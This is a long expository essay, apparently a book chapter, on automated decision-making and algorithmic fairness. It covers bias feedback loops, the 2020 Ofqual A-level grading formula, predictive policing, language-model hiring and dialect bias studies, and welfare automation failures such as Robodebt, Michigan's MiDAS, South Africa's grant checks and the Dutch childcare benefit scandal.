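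Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that human officials can be biased or corrupt. They mention American officials who wrote insurance guidelines that rated racially mixed neighbourhoods as less safe than white ones, and Boston police who took money from criminals in return for lenient treatment. Discretion also favours people who are willing to ask for it. Women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions, so a teacher who grants every request may still favour men.

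Unlike a human official, a program will not look out of the window to see who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study of comparable agencies by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system, a program that applies coded rules, fully supported them. Most errors came from cases where the system gave only partial support and staff relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the half-automated, screen-level office may be the worst of the three arrangements.

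Bail judges are a harder test, because they are highly trained and have the defendant's case in front of them. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared New York judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions. According to Alkhatib and Bernstein's summary, the result was that jailing could be cut by 40 per cent with no change in crime. If that is right, the judges were jailing many people they could safely have released, and whatever they noticed in the courtroom did not prevent those mistakes.

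The figure is an estimate, however, because past records can't show directly whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have skipped court or committed crimes if released. The finding is consistent with decades of research in clinical psychology and medicine showing that statistical methods outperform human experts at prediction (Saxena, 2023, *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*).

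The systems that agencies buy have a more mixed record. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite findings that bail software disproportionately recommended against bail for black men compared with white men. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports a study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues of a tool that scores calls about possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool's scores were racially biased, and the staff who screened the calls reduced the bias by overriding the tool. A fair comparison therefore has to be between a particular tool and the particular people it would replace.

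Discretion also cannot help people who never reach an official. New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment is automatic, so it can go to someone who would never have filled in a form. Automatic enrolment achieves more when more eligible people would otherwise fail to apply, but it requires the state to hold the right facts already. It would not help the girl on the boat, because the register would list the boatyard as her address.

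### How much discretion is enough?

The town could replace its three-mile rule with a standard, such as "children who cannot reasonably walk to school". Clerks could then give the boat family a pass without breaking the rule, but parents would find it harder to predict who qualifies, and two clerks could disagree about the same street. Green quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson's view that there is "no 'objective' solution" to the balance between rules and discretion. Arbitrary officials and rigid rules cause different harms, and no measurement can establish how many unfair refusals are as bad as one pass given to a clerk's friend.

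Evidence can still show how often each harm happens and which arrangements are bad by either side's standards. For example, a clerk who has no authority to depart from the rule and makes typing errors gives the town neither flexibility nor consistency.

How well software can replace an official also depends on how the law is written. Bovens and Zouridis point out that software easily handles laws with an if/then structure, but not laws that list interests for an official to weigh. There is therefore a strong case for automating child benefit and most speeding fines, where a few recorded facts decide thousands of similar cases. An official is much better suited to decide when a family asks for emergency help or a court considers taking a child into care, because the relevant facts differ from family to family and a mistake may be hard to undo.

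Bail decisions involve both prediction and judgement. A model may predict better than a judge whether a defendant will come back to court. But how many people the state should jail to prevent one crime is a value judgement, and a defendant may have missed a court date for a reason unlike any in past cases.

Bovens and Zouridis also suggest ways to let a largely automated office make exceptions. The law can include a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from the rules when the result is plainly unjust, and the agency can promise that staff will assess anyone's individual situation on request. The town could then let its program issue the ordinary passes and give one clerk the authority to grant the rest. But the program can't pick out the boat family for the clerk, because a postcode one mile from school looks normal, so the mother has to know that she can ask.

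## How do social divisions enter decisions that no person makes?

The bus-pass rule turned away boat families, although nobody meant it to. Larger systems can treat a whole social group worse in much the same way, even if no line in them mentions class, race or disability. The fix depends on how the division got into the system.

### Small groups count for little in an average

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error. A speech recogniser for a telephone helpline might serve 1,000 callers, 900 with the majority accent and 100 with a minority accent. If one version misunderstands 2 per cent of majority callers and 20 per cent of minority callers, it fails 18 + 20 = 38 people, or 3.8 per cent overall. If another misunderstands 5 per cent of each group, it fails 45 + 5 = 50 people, or 5 per cent. Developers who compare only the averages would choose the first version, although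 it misunderstands minority callers ten times as often as majority callers.

Nobody in this example has a view about accents, and the choice of version depends on the minority's share of callers. The uneven version's average error is 2 per cent plus 18 points multiplied by that share, so it reaches 5 per cent when the share is one sixth. In a town where a quarter of callers had the minority accent, the same developers using the same method would choose the even version.

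The gap can also widen by itself. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that developers retrain on data from whoever still uses them. People whom the service treats badly are more likely to leave, and the next version then gives their group even less weight. Suppose 90 majority and 10 minority callers join in every round, the recogniser's error rate is 2 per cent for the majority and 20 per cent for the minority, and the same percentage of each group leaves each round. The numbers settle when as many people leave as join, at 90/0.02 = 4,500 majority callers and 10/0.2 = 50 minority callers. The minority makes up 10 per cent of the people who try the service but only about 1 per cent of those who stay. This calculation leaves out retraining, which would make the recogniser even worse for the minority.

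Groups that start out equal can become unequal as a system is retrained. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups started with 1,000 users each and got about the same accuracy. Chance left one group slightly smaller, the retrained model fitted that group slightly less well, and after 500 rounds the group had almost disappeared from the data. The reason is easier to see in a simpler example, where half the users want the answer −1, half want +1, and the system picks the answer with the smallest average distance from what users want. The system can stay at 0 only while the groups are exactly equal in size, because one extra user on either side moves the best answer all the way to that side.

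Their remedy is to train the system to minimise the worst average error that could result from reweighting its users, within a set limit, instead of the average over the actual users. The developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, but they must decide how small a group they want to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the error of every group at least that large cannot exceed this worst average. In practice the method ignores people whose error is below a threshold and counts large errors much more heavily than small ones. If the helpline's developers judged each version by its worst-served group, they would compare 20 per cent with 5 per cent and choose the even version.

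To test this, the researchers had online workers retype tweets in African American English or standard American English using an autocomplete system. For the African American English tweets, the new training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Results for standard English fell only slightly. The researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed. The researchers also simulated the long-term effect on user numbers from the workers' answers rather than measuring it.

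Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions. The people for whom a system makes the largest errors may not be the group that has suffered discrimination. They may not be a social group at all, since someone feeding the system bad data looks much like a member of a minority. The paper's account of people leaving also fits a phone app better than a benefits agency, because claimants can't switch to another provider. They can stop applying, though, which has the same effect on the agency's data.

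### When a school's past decides a student's grade

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award A levels, the qualifications that most English universities use to select students. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have got and a ranking of the students in each subject.

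Ofqual explained in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) why it standardised the teachers' grades instead of simply using them. It wanted to prevent grade inflation, and the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. It also argued that using them would be unfair, because some schools were more generous than others and a student's result would have depended on how optimistic her teachers were.

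Ofqual illustrates the method with a school that had 35 students in one subject:

1. The exam boards looked up the school's results in that subject over three years. Of 89 earlier students, 6 had got an A*, or 6.7 per cent.
2. From national records they calculated how often students with given results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, went on to get each A-level grade.
3. They used those national rates to predict the A* share for the school's earlier students, 5.2 per cent, and for its 2020 students, 6.5 per cent. The new group was a little stronger on paper.
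4. They added the difference to the school's record, after scaling it down because they could trace GCSE results for only 89 per cent of the 2020 group. This gave 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9 per cent.
5. They laid the predicted shares over the teachers' ranking. The top three students got an A*, the next five an A, and so on down to the student in 35th place, who got a U, which is a fail.

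A last adjustment moved borderline students up or down so that the national totals came out as intended.

The student in 35th place failed because someone had to be ranked last and because 4 of the 89 students in earlier years had failed. Ofqual correctly stressed that a student's own earlier results did not dictate her grade, but this also meant that an outstanding student's results could not raise her prediction much. If nobody at a school had got an A* in three years and the 2020 group was no stronger than earlier ones, the formula predicted no A* grades there, however good the best student was. Her teachers had already submitted a grade for her, but in a large class the formula used only their ranking.

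The grading algorithm treated small classes differently. If fewer than five students took a subject at a school, the exam boards used the teachers' grades, and for five to 15 students they combined those grades with the algorithm's predictions (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021, *Grading gaps in summer 2020*). This is statistically sound, because a school's averages cannot reliably predict the results of four people. But FFT Education Datalab (2020) estimated that about one in ten A-level entries from independent schools, which charge fees, were in subjects with five or fewer students, a higher share than in other kinds of school or college.

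Teachers' grades were generally more generous than the formula's, so students exempt from the formula tended to benefit. The share of A and A* grades at private schools rose by 4.7 percentage points, more than double the rise at any kind of state school, according to Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020). Sixth-form and further education colleges, which teach many students aged 16 to 18 and had the largest classes, gained only 0.3 points. When Channel 4 FactCheck's *Did England exam system favour private schools* put the point to Ofqual, a spokesperson called the arrangements "the fairest possible". The formula did not include fees or social class, but it did include class size, which in England depends partly on what parents pay.

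Students received their results on 13 August 2020. The formula had graded 39 per cent of entries below the teacher's grade and about 2 per cent above it. Four days later Ofqual abandoned the formula and awarded each student the higher of the two grades.

Returning to human judgement did not close the gap between private and state schools. After the reversal, the share of A* grades had risen by 11 points in private schools and 6 points in state schools, Schools Week (2020) reported. The formula can't explain why these grades favoured private schools, because teachers had set them. The two systems did affect individuals differently. A teacher who overrates a class gives some students higher grades than they would have earned, whereas the formula could lower a student's grade because of how other students at her school had performed in 2017.

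In an official analysis with contributions from Ofqual and the Department for Education, Noden and colleagues later checked whether the formula had lowered some groups' grades more than others'. Black students had 20 per cent higher odds than white students of receiving results at least three grades below their teachers' assessments in total across three A levels. Once the researchers accounted for each student's school, the difference fell to 4 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Differences between schools accounted for more than 30 per cent of the variation, and differences between social groups for very little.

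They found this reassuring, and it does count against the idea that teachers ranked black students lower within a school. But the formula worked school by school, so one would expect a social division to enter through differences between schools, which an analysis that holds the school constant cannot detect. The researchers themselves suggest that black students may have been more likely to attend schools where everyone lost grades. Their analysis also leaves out anyone in a class of 15 or fewer, so it cannot measure the advantage of the small-class exemption. It also cannot establish which set of grades was more accurate, because nobody sat the exams.

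### Records of where the police went

In the A-level case the records of past results were at least accurate, but sometimes a system's own decisions determine what gets recorded. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police forces send patrols there. Officers record the crimes they see on patrol but cannot record what happens on streets they don't visit, and their records go into the next forecast.

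Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed such loops with a model of one officer and two areas. An urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for the other, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If she sees a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

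When both areas have the same crime rate, the mixture in the urn settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour it started with, so it does not show that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, each visit to the second area produces slightly more records, which lead to more visits, and in the long run the officer goes only there.

Crime reports from residents weaken the effect because they don't depend on where officers went, but Ensign and colleagues show that they do not remove it. In the data on Oakland, California, that the researchers used in their simulations, police records held 609 past incidents for the busiest area and 7 for an area picked at random. Estimates based on public health data put daily drug use in the two areas at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents. The police records differed by a factor of 87 and the estimated drug use by a factor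 of about 1.6. To match drug use, the busiest area should get 61 per cent of the patrols shared between the two. With patrol records alone, it ends up with all of them. If residents' reports count equally, the researchers' formula gives it about 66 per cent.

The runaway version depends on a system that learns mostly from what patrols find. A system aimed at drug offences might do this, since few people report them. The 66 per cent estimate is generous because it assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen, and Ensign and colleagues admit that there is considerable evidence against this. Their results come from mathematics and simulation, not from records of what any police force did.

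They also found a simple correction. If police go to an area 90 per cent of the time, the software should discard 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there, so that frequent visits no longer inflate the count. In the simulations, each area's share of patrols then settled close to its share of crime. A police sergeant who sends officers wherever her map shows the most incidents creates the same loop, without this correction.

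The same gap in the data affects other decisions. Employers only find out how well people work if they hire them, and lenders only find out who repays if they lend. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, a commentary by O'Sullivan (2026), describes this gap in benefit fraud detection, where agencies train their models on past investigations, which have been more common among poor and minority households.

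### Names, dialects and hiring

Language models learn from human writing and can pick up prejudices from it that no developer put there. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked about the person who had written each. The texts never mentioned race. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for the writers of the African American English versions, and in hypothetical trials they more often convicted those writers and sentenced them to death.

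When the researchers named the speaker's race openly, the same models mostly produced positive descriptions. Training with human feedback, in which people score a model's answers, had taught the models what not to say about black people but had not removed their reaction to dialect. A company that tested a model only by asking it about race would have found little prejudice. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so its figures are out of date, but its method is still a good way to look for prejudice.

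Later tests of hiring show that the direction of a bias is hard to predict. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, based on a 2024 thesis, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-4, 120 real résumés and changed only the name or the pronouns. Across all the models, women were about 14 per cent more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, though the researchers had expected the models to favour men. But most of the models offered women less money. The average gap was under 3 cents in the dollar, and the widest was 11 cents, in one model's offers for consulting jobs.

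The researchers also told the models to be fair and unbiased, or to give reasons for their answers. Neither instruction reliably reduced the differences, and asking for reasons made the models up to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone. An employer who adds a sentence about fairness to the prompt may therefore change who gets hired without making the process fairer.

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with paired statements, such as one favouring female managers and its mirror image favouring male ones, and collected 43,200 answers. All ten models leaned towards female managers over male ones and towards older workers over younger ones. They also leaned towards hiring with the help of AI over hiring by people alone. These results don't show whom the models would hire, because the models gave opinions about managers in general,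 not decisions about particular applicants.

Neither of these tests covers race or dialect, so they don't show whether the reaction that Hofmann and colleagues found still occurs. They do show that an employer can't assume that a model shares the prejudices of past recruiters, or that it has none. The employer has to test the particular model on the particular decision. This is fairly easy with software, which can be given the same résumé 50 times with different names, whereas a human recruiter would notice the repetition.

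### A wheelchair that moves backwards

A driverless car can injure people if it fails to recognise them or misjudges them. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has described testing simulations of automated vehicles with a friend's case. The friend pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, and the simulated vehicles drove into her. After the developers trained the systems on many more pictures of wheelchairs, Treviranus repeated the test, and the vehicles hit her friend with greater confidence. The extra pictures showed people moving forwards in the usual way, so they strengthened the systems' mistaken expectation of how her friend would move.

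This is one person's account of simulations from the 2010s, and it does not measure how today's cars behave. The extra pictures gave wheelchair users more weight in the average, but the woman who moves backwards was still a tiny share of wheelchair users.

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and puts out its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses that school year, some of them after the company updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall in December. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own investigation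 in January 2026.

The traffic law on school buses is explicit, and Waymo knew about it and included school buses in the objective, but its cars still got some cases wrong. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, often because they are impatient or looking at a phone, and Waymo says its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. That comparison matters more for overall safety than a count of 19 cases. But a parent in Austin can't learn from it whether the cars' remaining mistakes fall mainly on children, nor can a wheelchair user learn whether they fall on her, unless the safety figures are broken down by who was in the road.

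### Deleting the label, and choosing a measure

Removing race, sex or disability from the data does little, because other facts carry the same information. O'Sullivan lists postcodes, gaps in employment and patterns of language, and the dialect study shows how little information a model needs. Gaps in employment are common among people who have been ill or have cared for children. Leaving out the label can also do harm. Without it, an agency can't compare its error rates across groups, and the helpline's developers could not direct minority callers to a recogniser trained on their accent. None of this justifies treating a label as grounds for suspicion, as Dutch officials did with nationality when they checked childcare benefits.

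An agency that keeps the labels has to decide which comparison matters, and reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to miss their hearing. District A has 100 defendants, 50 of whom will miss it, perhaps because the bus service is poor. District B also has 100, 20 of whom will miss it. In each district, the model flags 80 per cent of those who will miss the hearing, and 80 per cent of its flags are correct.

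| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss the hearing | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of people who would have come but got a flag | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A judge can trust a flag equally in both districts, but a defendant who would have come to court is four times as likely to be flagged if she lives in District A. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that a model whose flags are equally reliable in two groups cannot also make both kinds of mistake equally often in both, unless the groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome it predicts or the model makes no wrong flags.

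The conflict comes from the arithmetic, not the software, so a judge's decisions would show it too if anyone tabulated them. Software forces someone to choose a measure, or at least makes the choice visible afterwards. The people harmed by mistakes will often prefer a different measure from the officials who rely on the flags. A free bus to the court from District A would reduce the conflict by bringing the two rates closer together, which no adjustment to the model can do.

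O'Sullivan objects to balancing error rates in a system whose purpose is wrong. If an agency flagged poor families for fraud investigation at the same rate in every ethnic group, he would still condemn the practice as mass surveillance of the poor. He would object equally if the agency used human inspectors, though it could not afford to inspect nearly as many families that way.

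## What happened when officials were taken out of decisions on welfare payments?

Several governments have let software stop, refuse or reclaim welfare payments without an official reviewing each case. Schemes in Australia, Michigan, South Africa and Britain wrongly treated large numbers of people as having too much money, committing fraud or having moved abroad. Records from later court cases and inquiries into some of these schemes help to show whether the lack of an official caused the harm. In the Netherlands, officials stayed involved throughout, but tens of thousands of families still suffered.

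### Australia: an average taken for a fact

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and a fortnight's payment falls as that fortnight's earnings rise. The tax office usually holds only a yearly total from each employer. In 2015 the government began a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover money from people whose yearly total looked too high for the earnings they had reported. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that followed, found that the scheme reached back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on *income averaging*, which divides a year's earnings equally among the 26 fortnights.

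Suppose, to simplify, that the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and that each dollar earned above 150 dollars a fortnight reduces it by 60 cents. A student claims the benefit from July to December, while she has no job. She then graduates and works from January to June for 2,000 dollars a fortnight, earning 26,000 dollars in 13 of the year's 26 fortnights. She was entitled to the full 600 dollars each fortnight she was out of work, so she owes nothing.

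Averaging turns the 26,000 dollars into 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. Someone earning that much would be due only 600 − 0.6 × 850 = 90 dollars, so the student appears to have been overpaid by 510 dollars in each fortnight without work. Over 13 fortnights, the debt comes to 6,630 dollars. The agency could add a 10 per cent recovery fee, bringing the total to 7,293 dollars.

Averaging is harmless for some people. The table applies the same simplified benefit to four people over two fortnights.

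| Earnings in the two fortnights | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 780 | 780 | No error |
| 400 and 600 | 780 | 780 | No error |
| 0 and 1,000 | 690 | 780 | Claimant appears underpaid by 90 |
| 0 and 2,000 | 600 | 180 | False debt of 420 |

The benefit runs out once earnings reach 1,150 dollars a fortnight, so the last claimant's earnings above that level didn't reduce her benefit any further in the fortnight when she earned them. Averaging moves them into the fortnight when she had no work, where they do reduce it. The method is therefore safe for people with steady jobs and worst for people who move between benefits and a decent wage. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the data for the Royal Commission, points to students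 in particular, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Before 2015, staff picked out roughly 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, software sent a letter and the recipient had to account for her earnings online, sometimes for a job she had left years before. If she didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, the program used an average of her earnings. By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Staff were more involved in later versions of the scheme, but they still raised debts from averages.

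Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides, TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports.

Many people had noticed the error. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. Whiteford warned about it in 2017, and recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought at the time officials couldn't possibly have done it. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice,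 requiring urgent reform*. The agency did not take those cases to the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its decisions, so each win helped only the person who had appealed. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by APRA, the Australian financial regulator, but the government kept the scheme for another three years. It backed down in November 2019, when a test case was about to succeed in the Federal Court.

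Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, had expected to explain how a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that the many other ways the scheme failed the public had startled her. She concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Her 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

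In 2020 the government agreed to refund more than 720 million dollars, drop demands for another 400 million and pay 400,000 people 112 million in compensation, about 280 dollars each. The inquiry then uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account, and the claimants' lawyers went back to court. In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further 475 million dollars for about 125,000 registered claimants (SBS News, 2026, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*), an average of 3,800 dollars each. The company that funded the lawsuit has since gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

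AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government also plans a law exempting the payments from tax and income tests. Without the exemption, the compensation could count as income.

### Michigan: silence counted as fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to manage claims and detect fraud. Employers reported wages by quarter, but claimants reported earnings by week. To compare them, MiDAS averaged each quarter's wages across its weeks, a method called *income spreading*. If a worker earned 1,000 dollars a week for half a quarter and then lost her job, spreading gave her about 500 dollars in every week, including the weeks when she truthfully reported no earnings. MiDAS flagged the difference as possible fraud.

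The agency had removed the adjudicator, the official who decides whether a claimant was wrong and, if so, whether she lied. Instead, MiDAS put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account and automatically recorded fraud if she didn't reply within ten days. Many claimants had stopped collecting benefits long before and had no reason to check the account. A fraud finding could mean repaying the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a person who had received $3,000 might owe $15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

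Neither the data nor the questionnaire could show whether a claimant meant to deceive. She might misreport a week's pay because the form confused her or because she gave the gross figure instead of the net one. An adjudicator would normally have to distinguish such a mistake from a lie, but MiDAS had only a mismatch in the data and often an unanswered message.

Lawyers for claimants saw the pattern first, because client after client came to them with the same unexplained accusation. A federal lawsuit followed in 2015, and that August the agency stopped using the software to decide fraud cases without human involvement. The state then reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made on its own and found that 20,965 (93 per cent) were wrong. By then some of the accused had gone bankrupt. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue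 the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

The state also reviewed about 22,600 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. Of these, 44 per cent were wrong.

### South Africa: every deposit is income

The Social Relief of Distress grant, the South African payment from the funeral example, began in May 2020, when the pandemic had left many people without work. Automating it from early on had benefits. The state set it up quickly, and more than 16 million people received it in the early stages, according to the High Court judgment by Twala (2025) in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

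An applicant qualifies only if she has less than 624 rand a month. The South African Social Security Agency (Sassa) checks this against government databases and, through an automated process, against her bank account. If deposits in a month exceed 624 rand, Sassa refuses her for that month.

Applicants for South Africa's other means-tested grants can get help from staff at an office, but applicants for this one could not. Besides funeral collections, the check counted as income any money the applicant was holding for someone else and the wages of a relative who used the same account.

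People whom Sassa refused could appeal, but the regulations barred them from submitting evidence they had not given when they applied. The online application form had no place for a funeral notice or a letter from a cousin, so applicants could not submit these on appeal either. The government conceded in court that this rule was too narrow. The organisations that brought the case say that 99 per cent of appeals fail, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. Appeals that consider only the information behind the first decision will mostly confirm it whether it was right or wrong, so the figure is weak evidence that the first decisions were correct.

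When the state tightened the rules in April 2022, applications dropped within a month from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The bank check was not the only cause. The state also lowered the income limit from 595 to 350 rand and made the online form the only way to apply, and the judgment does not separate the effects of these changes. After another lawsuit the limit rose to 624 rand, and by March 2023 approvals had recovered to 8.3 million. About nine million people now have approval, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026).

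The databases were also unreliable. The claimants' organisations cited a 2021 report suggesting that Sassa was using unemployment records one to two years old and wrongly rejected 35 per cent of eligible applicants, or about 4.5 million of 13 million people. That estimate predates the 2022 rules, but both sides in court accepted that the databases were out of date, and several claimants gave sworn statements that they had lost the grant because of old entries.

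South Africa's Treasury argued that a grant paid to millions needs protection against fraud, and that bank accounts were the most reliable evidence of a person's income. It also argued that ignoring gifts and loans could raise the cost by up to 60 billion rand a year. Judge Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary, and he let the form go on asking about gifts and other help. But he found that the bank check could not distinguish income from other money, and that Sassa had called it a blunt instrument in its own reports. He concluded that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

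His order of January 2025 defined income as money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. It also allowed people to apply at Sassa's offices and submit new evidence on appeal, and it struck down the bank and database checks. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa's R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*.

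### Britain: a family that never came back

Families in Britain generally lose child benefit if they leave the country for more than eight weeks. In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays it, began matching claims against Home Office travel records to find parents who had emigrated. The government expected to save £350 million over five years. If the records showed a family leaving but not returning, HMRC stopped the payment and wrote to ask for proof that the family still lived in the UK.

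The travel records were incomplete. Families in Northern Ireland often fly home through Dublin and drive across an open land border, so the records showed a departure and no return. Some parents had booked a flight but never boarded it. Others had taken a holiday, and a gap in the data made them appear to have left permanently.

In an earlier trial, HMRC had also checked whether a parent was still paying tax through a British employer, but it dropped this check when it expanded the scheme. The check was a second search of HMRC's own computers and needed no caseworker. With it, HMRC could have identified many of these families as residents without asking them anything.

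HMRC suspended payments to about 23,500 families. Parents complained to journalists and members of parliament in the autumn of 2025, and HMRC's checks later found that most of the families were still entitled. HMRC apologised, repaid them, restored the employment check and agreed to give parents a month to reply before it stopped a payment. The mistaken suspensions did harm, because a family on a low income may need the money that week, but HMRC changed its procedure within weeks of the first press reports.

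### The Netherlands: officials in the loop

The lack of a person does not seem to explain all of this, because a Dutch system with officials in it did no better. Dutch parents who use registered childcare can receive a benefit that covers much of the cost. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks afterwards. From 2013 it used a risk model to score each application, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores.

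One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* says that officials received no explanation of why an application had a high score. They knew only that the model had marked it as suspicious, and they looked for something wrong.

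The tax authority read the law on repayment as all or nothing. If a family received 10,000 euros in a year and had to contribute 1,000 itself, but could prove only 900 of that, the authority reclaimed the whole 10,000. A proportionate recovery might have been around 1,000 euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the authority's reading until October 2019. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros because of a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own share.

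Officials' own decisions made things worse. An anti-fraud team treated all parents who used a childminding agency suspected of fraud as a group, on the working assumption that 80 per cent of them were cheating. It stopped their payments before examining their cases. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments.

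In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority concluded in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that year, and members of parliament, journalists and a few lawyers spent the next two years obtaining the files. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned a month later. It had already promised at least 30,000 euros to each affected parent, and tens of thousands of parents have since qualified.

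The model contributed to these decisions but did not make any of them alone. Two applicants with equally incomplete paperwork had different chances of having it noticed, partly because of their nationality. The law made the consequences ruinous for the families officials examined.

### How much did the missing person matter?

| Scheme | What officials still did | What claimants had to do | Fault in the rule |
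|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Little at first, more later | Produce old payslips | Ignored when people had earned their money |
| MiDAS | Nothing, in the fully automated cases | Answer a questionnaire within ten days | Took a mismatch as proof of fraud |
| South African grant | Nothing, in the bank check | Appeal without new evidence | Counted every deposit as income |
| British child benefit | Dealt with replies after payment had stopped | Prove that they lived in the UK | Took an incomplete travel record as proof of emigration |
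| Dutch childcare benefit | Reviewed files and reclaimed money | Document a whole year's payments | Reclaimed everything for a small gap |

Michigan comes closest to a direct measurement of what human review adds, because the state reviewed findings both with and without staff. If the 22,427 automated findings had been wrong at the 44 per cent rate of those involving staff, about 9,900 would have been wrong instead of 20,965. Taken at face value, human involvement would have prevented slightly more than half of the false accusations. However, staff did not handle a random sample, and they may have taken the clearer cases. Even with staff involved, an error rate of 44 per cent is far too high for accusations of fraud. The staff were still working from the software's mismatches and under the same penalties.

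Officials in Australia had mattered partly because their slow pace limited how many people the department could harm before someone stopped it. Even if staff had wrongly averaged the income in every case, at 20,000 cases a year they would have harmed fewer than 90,000 people in the time that Robodebt ran. The scheme reached more than 400,000, because cheap letters removed that limit. The limit had also left many genuine overpayments uncollected, which is why the government wanted to remove it.

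Careful officials would probably not have prevented most of the harm in South Africa, because the budget was too small. The state accepted that about 18.3 million people fell below the income limit, but it budgeted for at most 10.5 million. Even if caseworkers had identified every eligible person, the budget would still have left out 7.8 million. The bank check largely affected which poor people went without, and it favoured those whose relatives didn't send them money. It also made the shortfall look like a series of individual refusals. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the case, told Daily Maverick that the barriers came after the Treasury had fixed the budget. The government denies that it designed them to exclude people who qualify.

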